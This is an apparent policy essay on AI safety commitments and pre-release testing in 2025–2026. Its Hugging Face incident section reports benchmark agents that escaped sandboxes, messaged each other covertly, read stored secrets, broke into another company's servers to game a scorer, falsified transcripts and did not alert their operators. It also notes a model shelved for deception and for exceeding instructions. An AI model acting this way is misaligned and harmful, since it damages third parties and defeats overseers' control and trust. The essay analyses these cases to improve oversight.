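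This is less reassuring for safety than it sounds, because many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing. If an attack has 20 steps that must all work, a model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time completes the attack 12 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time completes it 82 per cent of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues' point helps a developer who tests the individual steps and can see those scores improve, but a developer who tests only the whole attack would still be surprised.

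To allow for surprises, Anthropic's first policy required its tests to leave a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In an October 2024 revision, the company disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this margin, and that no current technique could predict such a margin with confidence. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving smoothly with scale. The same revision extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

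Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the largest departure from that smooth trend so far. Anthropic's earlier models had stayed close to a straight line on its internal capability scale, but Mythos Preview was well above it. The estimated acceleration depends on where one assumes the trend steepened. If it steepened at Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times. If it steepened at the later Opus 4.6, progress rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times, though the second slope in that estimate relies on very little data. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human researchers rather than to help from AI. Its next model, Opus 4.7, came out nine days later and was back on the old line, so in April Mythos Preview looked more like one exceptional model than a lasting change of pace.

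Evidence from other developers suggests a different break, about a year and a half earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to four measures of progress. On three of them, the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models such as o1, with a one-off jump followed by improvement two to three times as fast as that of other models. The fourth measure, a set of programming puzzles with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that accelerated were heavy on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Hacking is much the same, but laboratory biology mostly isn't, so models could reach a hacking threshold abruptly and a biology threshold slowly.

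Anthropic noticed what Mythos Preview could do before releasing it, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In the first weeks they found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. The claim that capabilities arrive gradually therefore held in a weak form, since tests caught the ability after it had emerged but before the public had it. METR judged that the model could do software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, which was near the upper limit of what METR could then measure.

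### May 2025: safeguards for a danger nobody had confirmed

Anthropic first had to apply its if-then rule on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It could not do so for Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. In one trial, people asked to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 25 per cent with only the internet and 63 per cent with Opus 4. The plans made with Opus 4 were much better but still contained many mistakes, and nobody knew exactly how much help from a model would be too dangerous.

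Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. Programs called classifiers scanned users' messages and the model's answers and blocked help with such weapons. The company also tightened security for its model weights. It later concluded that the safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost. Some of its rivals built similar classifiers.

Anthropic thereby reversed the burden of proof. The policy described safeguards for a model that had an ability, but the company applied them to a model that might have it. A rule used this way can still work if the third claim fails, because an inconclusive test leads to more protection. But the safeguard must not be too burdensome to adopt on suspicion alone. A company can run a classifier to guard against a danger that may not exist, but it is much less likely to stop developing new models for the same reason.

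Eight days before the activation, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required it to protect the weights from sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have been right that few companies could defend against such people, but the change still narrowed its duty just before that duty first applied.

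The tests did not get more conclusive. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported, its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low. Those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high, either. It had supported a long trial with volunteers in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ended more powerful models were already available. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". (Whether the tests measure what they should is a separate problem, which belongs with rules that rely on them.)

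The company was also finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for AI research. On 10 February it decided that Opus 4.6 had not, but the decision relied more on judgement than the company would have liked. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for strong new models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

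### February 2026: the end of the promise to pause

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It drops the promise to pause unless safeguards were ready, though an appendix keeps some commitments that depend on what competitors do. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but it would have had that freedom without any policy.

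Anthropic gave three reasons. The zone of ambiguity made the public case for action by other companies and governments weak, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. For the last reason, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND on the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considered this level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

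With that third reason, Anthropic admitted that the fourth technical claim, that safeguards would arrive in time, had failed for the most dangerous levels. It could have nominally kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and it deserves some credit from its critics for saying so.

Anthropic replaced the pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but isn't bound to meet, and Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The goals have had some effect. One was an automated way of finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards, that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders who had searched for them for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that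 the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the first Risk Report's section on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic had drawn too much from a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it. METR found roughly this pattern at Anthropic that autumn.

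Other critics object to the removal of the pause itself. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions the statement among signs of a wider break between the company and safety researchers. The organisers cited the February decision. A promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to decide whether to stop for any model. The reply is that a promise the company expected to break would have misled people who relied on it. Both points are fair, and they suggest that the promise was never as strong as it looked.

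### Whether one company's restraint helps

The fifth claim is the least technical of the five and the most disputed. If three companies are close to developing the same dangerous ability and the most careful one stops, a less careful one will develop it only slightly later, so a unilateral pause could even raise the total risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful developer lowers everyone's risk through a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its good practices, partly because they lose recruits to a firm known for them. He accepts that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

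OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks soon after Anthropic did, and lawmakers in California, New York and Europe later made such documents compulsory, which is evidence that others copy a leading company's safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that rivals copy its racing too. If Anthropic's best practice is still far short of what superintelligent AI would need, as he believes, getting everyone to adopt it sooner does not justify the racing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting companies set the pace at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow down.

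How much a company's pause achieves depends largely on its lead over rivals. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week pause uses up half the lead, and a pause of more than three months lets a rival reach the dangerous capability first. After that, the pause no longer delays the capability's arrival in the world. It can still give the company time to secure its model weights, which is worth doing whatever its rivals do, because a thief who copied them would have the capability without any of the safeguards.

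### November 2026: a threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. The first is for a model to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to see, or expect to see, capabilities improve at twice both the rate it would see without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it had sustained before such help. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely.

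Anthropic made the announcement in the documents for its share sale. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the later one concerns a trend rather than a single model. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

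It makes sense to let expected acceleration count toward triggering a commitment, because Anthropic measures progress mainly through benchmark scores, which show a faster trend only months after the research behind it. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than a forecast, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

METR had published the best outside evidence five days earlier. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

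| What METR estimated | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall speed-up on well-specified tasks | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95 per cent confidence) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with all developers' models | 1.4 times | |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | about 80 per cent | substantially uncertain |

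*The comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025.*

The central figures imply that progress without AI's contribution would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate (1 + 0.9 × 0.2), so AI would account for most of the change. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

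Such wide ranges make it hard to tell whether a threshold of exactly two has been crossed. Anthropic's public Risk Report of August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain estimate in the private version, where Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part, read the later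 assessment and decided that the company had now crossed the threshold. She published that view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), four days before Anthropic announced the same conclusion.

In April, Anthropic estimated that AI would double overall progress only once its staff's productivity gain was roughly ten times what it was then. Seven months later, it expected to reach that doubling. Either the gain had grown enormously or, more probably, the April estimate was much too reassuring.

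Outsiders cannot fully check METR's work. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR states there that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other developers. That danger is real, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about the company without seeing the evidence the company withheld. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

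### What followed from meeting it

Under the original policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy replaces that obligation with plans to keep central records of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and systematically test alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. The search depends on monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December that monitoring is getting harder because models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning. Anthropic recommends stronger measures to the whole industry, but says in the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

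On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until January, at least six weeks, although no promise required it to. The main reasons were to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than a hundred others, and might extend the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent.

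Anthropic thus did something like what its old policy required, nine months after removing the requirement. This is evidence that a company can hold back without a binding rule, but weaker evidence that it will do so again, since the same people can choose differently when a delay would hurt the company more. Amodei himself wants legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly stronger model to develop the next one, while Anthropic is currently trying a 14-day wait.

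### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In the same year, OpenAI rated two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that both had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every run that finished, which it considered support for the rating. The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. Still, an earlier OpenAI model had never broken into this network, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April. Testers who evaluated models every six months could have missed most of that progress.

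In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In mid-November 2026, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a Critical model, with more safeguards around it. By then it had also introduced safety cases and extra reviews before release, so it may have judged that it had met the condition.

### Which promises held

The companies have mostly kept their promises to publish risk reports and frameworks, and several laws now require something similar. METR could catch the gap between 1.97 and "less than 2" only because Anthropic had written its estimate down. Security measures and classifiers have also lasted, and the reasons for them don't depend on any threshold. Stolen weights are dangerous at every level of ability, and a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons does little harm if the model would have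 been of little use to the attacker.

Companies have kept and expanded outside review, though they set its terms. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. The trust can't make the company publish what the reviewers see.

Anthropic rewrote its commitments when they were about to become burdensome. It changed the protection against insiders just before the security standard took effect, and the pause after tests could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the thresholds. These commitments depended most on the assumptions that failed. No test could show that the danger was absent, and no single company could build the highest safeguards, so keeping the promise to pause might have meant stopping for years while others continued. A court or regulator could have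 held Anthropic to that promise, but a company that can amend its own promise will usually do so before breaking it.

Securities law, which was written without AI in mind, also produced the clearest disclosure of the year. A company selling shares must describe its risks accurately, whatever turns out to be true about benchmarks, so Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold.

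## Rules that rely on tests before release

Companies use tests to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and they usually run the most important ones shortly before release. Governments have also written rules that focus on the period just before release. Drug regulators similarly want to see trial results before a drug goes on sale, because it can do little harm to the public while it is still in the laboratory.

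For AI, this approach rests on three technical claims: that danger begins at release, that a model behaves in tests much as it will in use, and that testers can make the tests hard enough for a dangerous model to fail. The first claim was reasonable when models only answered questions. It proved false in July 2026, when OpenAI models left an internal test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The other two were never exactly true, and they have become less true as models have improved.

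### Where the rules put the tests

The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that shows developers how to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories run light evaluations at various points during development, but must complete a full assessment of a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market. By then they must also send a report on the tests to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian law, applies its risk assessment to models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internally used models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight.

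Companies also have their own release reviews. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies set times for evaluation, such as during training, before deployment and after deployment. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High level of dangerous ability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

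In the United States, Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI before it in early December 2026, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much depends on the moment of release:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the plainest gate, since a developer would need approval before it released an advanced model.
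- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, which leaves it less clear what a model would have to pass.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see models earlier. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

OpenAI also wants tests before release, and in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) it asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that run the tests.

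### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. In early July, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. It ran thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working through a task by itself. Each agent was supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, and to have no contact with the others. Most of the agents behind the break-in ran on a research prototype, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

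OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the alert of 27 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal OpenAI service |
| 26 May | An agent gets onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent it |
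| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents moving through OpenAI's network, and staff on call let the evaluation continue |
| 4 July | The agents' heavy use of the internal service makes it crash |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and restarts its tests, and agents soon get back online and set up a shared message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents find login details that Hugging Face users had exposed, then break into the company's servers |
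| 13–19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own research systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They did much of this within 13 hours. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including the login details for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert.

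OpenAI had three chances to stop this before Hugging Face suffered any damage. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The alert came a month later, and the crash came a week after that. But the managers who dealt with the crash did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, and they restarted the same kind of test with the same prototype. OpenAI accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of these signals.

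Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, without knowing who was behind it. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) counts the delay from the weekend of 11 July. OpenAI says it linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and notified Hugging Face promptly. Both accounts can be true, because for most of those ten days OpenAI apparently had not noticed that its agents were attacking another company.

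### What the investigators found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. They were Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

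The agents did all this to cheat on the benchmark. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to fool the program that scored their answers. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems would hold clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they continued because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

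Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and then carried on. Some refused. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training. During one training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed the systems around their task for hidden files and weak points, and the training then reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI thinks this grew out of other training that teaches agents to work together.

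For the outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they say this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. They did not examine the earlier warnings in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, or the company's response. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did that week, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how it missed the signs.

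### Why no release gate applied

OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so the company had no reason to put it through a release review. OpenAI (2026) also explains that it had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The test was meant to measure the most the models could do, and a model that refuses to attack would score misleadingly low.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, even if nobody plans to release it. But in July the company had not yet given any model that rating. It first did so for GPT-6 Astra, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. The rule also has a problem that better wording alone would not fix. OpenAI learns whether a model is Critical by testing it, so it has to run the test before it knows which safeguards the model needs. If the sandbox is only strong enough for a weaker model, the test itself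 is dangerous.

Better tests would not have helped much, because the existing ones had already given fair warning. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published a day after the disclosure, argues that the models' ability to do this should have surprised nobody. Several independent benchmarks had shown that leading models could find unknown flaws in real software and combine them in an attack. The UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, a task the institute estimated would take human experts several working days. The institute had also seen a model with an accidentally impossible task try to get into the test's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Epoch AI would have found the exact details hard to predict, and it regards the models' choice to attack at all as a separate and very important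 matter.

The claim that tests can reveal a dangerous ability held up well here, but the assumption about when the results would matter failed. OpenAI used evidence of hacking ability to choose safeguards for customers, but not to decide how tightly to contain the next test.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI tuned its monitoring during the investigation to spot this sort of behaviour.

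### The European duty to report incidents

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI told the office about the break-in, but it is less clear whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Constantin also warns that the rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the break-in.

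The Act may not cover internal prototypes. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market or into service, and a prototype that attacks somebody during a test seems to fit that exclusion. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a provider builds from one large pretraining run as a single model, so a prototype that shares its pretraining with a product could count as part of that product.

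The argument for a duty to report the July break-in is stronger because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had put on the market. If only the prototype had been involved, the argument would have been weaker, although Hugging Face would have suffered much the same harm. It makes little sense for the duty to depend on whether the model was on the market, because an official who wants to know whether AI agents are escaping from tests needs the report in either case.

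The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at a software company may cause none of these. The Code of Practice is more helpful because it specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories five days to report them. Those five days start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which for OpenAI was 20 July. This deadline can stop a company from hiding an incident, but only monitoring can shorten the time it takes to notice one.

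### How well tests predict behaviour in use

OpenAI later built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. A model's behavior in a product is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in a bare test environment, where it has the same abilities but far fewer restraints.

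Models can also behave worse in use than in tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model for long, open-ended tasks that OpenAI gave to some of its staff. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted than a short test offers. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

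According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts, testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Testers also need an accurate record of what a model did. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts from agents and found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them.

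Other tests have become too easy. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card, a document describing the model's tests. The system card reported that the model solved nearly everything in Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic concluded that its hacking benchmarks could no longer track progress. METR's software tasks and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks also became too easy during the year. METR wrote harder tasks, and by November the best public models could complete some that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

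If every model passes a test, testers can't use it to identify which models are dangerous. When the test measures an ability, a perfect score shows that the model has at least that much of it, but not how much more. Testers can write harder tasks, but this takes months, and the tasks cost more to run because each attempt lasts longer.

Harder tests can also be more dangerous to run. No OpenAI model had solved any of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, which made up more than a fifth of the total, and these were the tasks that led agents to look for help outside the sandbox. OpenAI now trains its models to recognise a broken or impossible task and stop or ask for clarification. That should help, but a tester often can't be sure in advance whether a hacking task is impossible or just very difficult, and a model that gives up early will seem less capable than it is.

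OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's response to these problems, which combines evidence from fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and staff use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which testers try hard to provoke bad behaviour. Only monitoring covers what a model does in actual use, and it can catch a problem only after the model has started to cause it.

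### GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months after the break-in, a release review did stop a model. On 28 September, hours after *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news, OpenAI confirmed that it had called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company did so because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back.

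OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is most dangerous on those tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the cancellation delayed a stronger product by weeks.

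Tests of GPT-6 Astra had shown a Critical level of hacking ability, but OpenAI released it in September with stronger safeguards. A company can limit users' access to a dangerous ability, for example by blocking certain requests. It is much harder to protect users from a model that misleads them about its own work, so it makes sense that a bad result on deception stopped a release even though a bad result on hacking had not.

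This is evidence that tests before release can work, though OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. It shows only that the review can stop a model whose faults appear during the tests. If another model had the same faults but did not show them during the tests, OpenAI would have released it, and nobody outside the company would yet know about the faults.

### What a pass and a fail are worth

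A failed test remains useful evidence even when a passed one has lost most of its value. Suppose, for example, that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous and that the test wrongly fails 10 per cent of the safe ones. Of the 80 safe models, 8 then fail and 72 pass. The total numbers that fail and pass depend on how many of the 20 dangerous models the test catches.

| | Test catches 90% | Test catches 50% |
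|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that fail | 18 | 10 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 2 / 74 = 2.7% | 10 / 82 = 12.2% |
| Chance that a model that fails is dangerous | 18 / 26 = 69% | 10 / 18 = 56% |

Before the test, any given model had a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. A pass on the better test lowers that chance to 2.7 per cent, while a pass on the weaker one leaves it above 10 per cent. A fail on either test raises it to well over 50 per cent.

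The difference is even larger for tests of ability, because false alarms are rare. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, it has that ability, unless the testers set up the test incorrectly. This holds even if the test would miss many other dangerous models.

The result also depends on what share of new models are dangerous before testing. If half were, a model that passed would still have a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous with the better test and a 36 per cent chance with the weaker one. Models are becoming more capable and the tests are becoming less likely to catch a dangerous one, and both trends make a pass weaker evidence of safety.

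A second test helps if it misses different models from the first. Two tests that each catch half of the dangerous models would together catch three quarters if their misses are unrelated. If both miss the same models, for instance because both are too short, the second adds nothing. All these catch rates are hypothetical. To measure a real one, testers would need many models that they already knew to be dangerous.

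There is therefore good reason to block a model after a bad result, even if the tests are poor. The weak part of such a rule is what it permits after a good result. If a pass means that the developer can stop monitoring the model, or that officials stop asking about it, the rule depends on how often the tests catch problems, which nobody knows. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement could be useful even with quite bad tests, as long as approval didn't end the developer's other duties.

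### Reviews that start earlier

OpenAI changed its rules several times after July. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as signs of growing risk. The company paused some reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of Astra's class, the requirement covers any use with tools. It also applies to prototypes that OpenAI will never sell.

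In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that companies should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied. It also doubts whether they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release, and requires a review before the model moves from one stage to the next. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the research stage. Models are trained without an internet connection. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds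 of giving the order.

The 35 seconds would not have made much difference on 27 June, because the staff who saw the alert decided there was no need to stop the test. Under another of OpenAI's new rules, responders should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Pausing is now the default, so the rule works even if responders don't understand what the agents are doing, as was the case in late June and early July. It will also interrupt some harmless research, and OpenAI says its new controls have already been costly and slow.

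These reviews still rely on tests and monitors, so they share some of the release gate's weaknesses. But if one stage misses a problem, a later one may still catch it. The research stage also depends less on predicting what a model will do. For example, keeping a training run off the internet protects outsiders even if the model is dangerous and hides it, unless the model can break out of the isolation.

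Outsiders now see more of this work too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. METR also wants independent researchers to investigate the root cause after an incident, including whether particular training runs taught the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would fix it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Such an inquiry is worth having even if the model passed every test, and whether or not the developer meant to release it.

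## The American ban on cancer-causing food additives

Since 1958, American companies have had to show that a food additive is safe before they can sell it. For most hazards, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether the amount people will eat could hurt them. But under the Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney of New York, the FDA may not treat an additive as safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". One sound animal study can be enough to rule out an additive, however little of it people eat and however useful it is.

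Congress put the Delaney Clause into the Food Additives Amendment of 1958 and passed similar versions for colours in 1960 and for animal drugs in 1968. The harm it addresses is cancer, and its proxy for that harm is tumours in people or test animals. An FDA finding that an additive caused such tumours triggers a duty to keep the additive out of food.

### What Congress believed

Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, identifies two premises behind the clause: that animal experiments show which substances can cause cancer in people, and that nobody could determine a safe dose for some carcinogens. The ban also looked manageable because few additives seemed likely to cause cancer.

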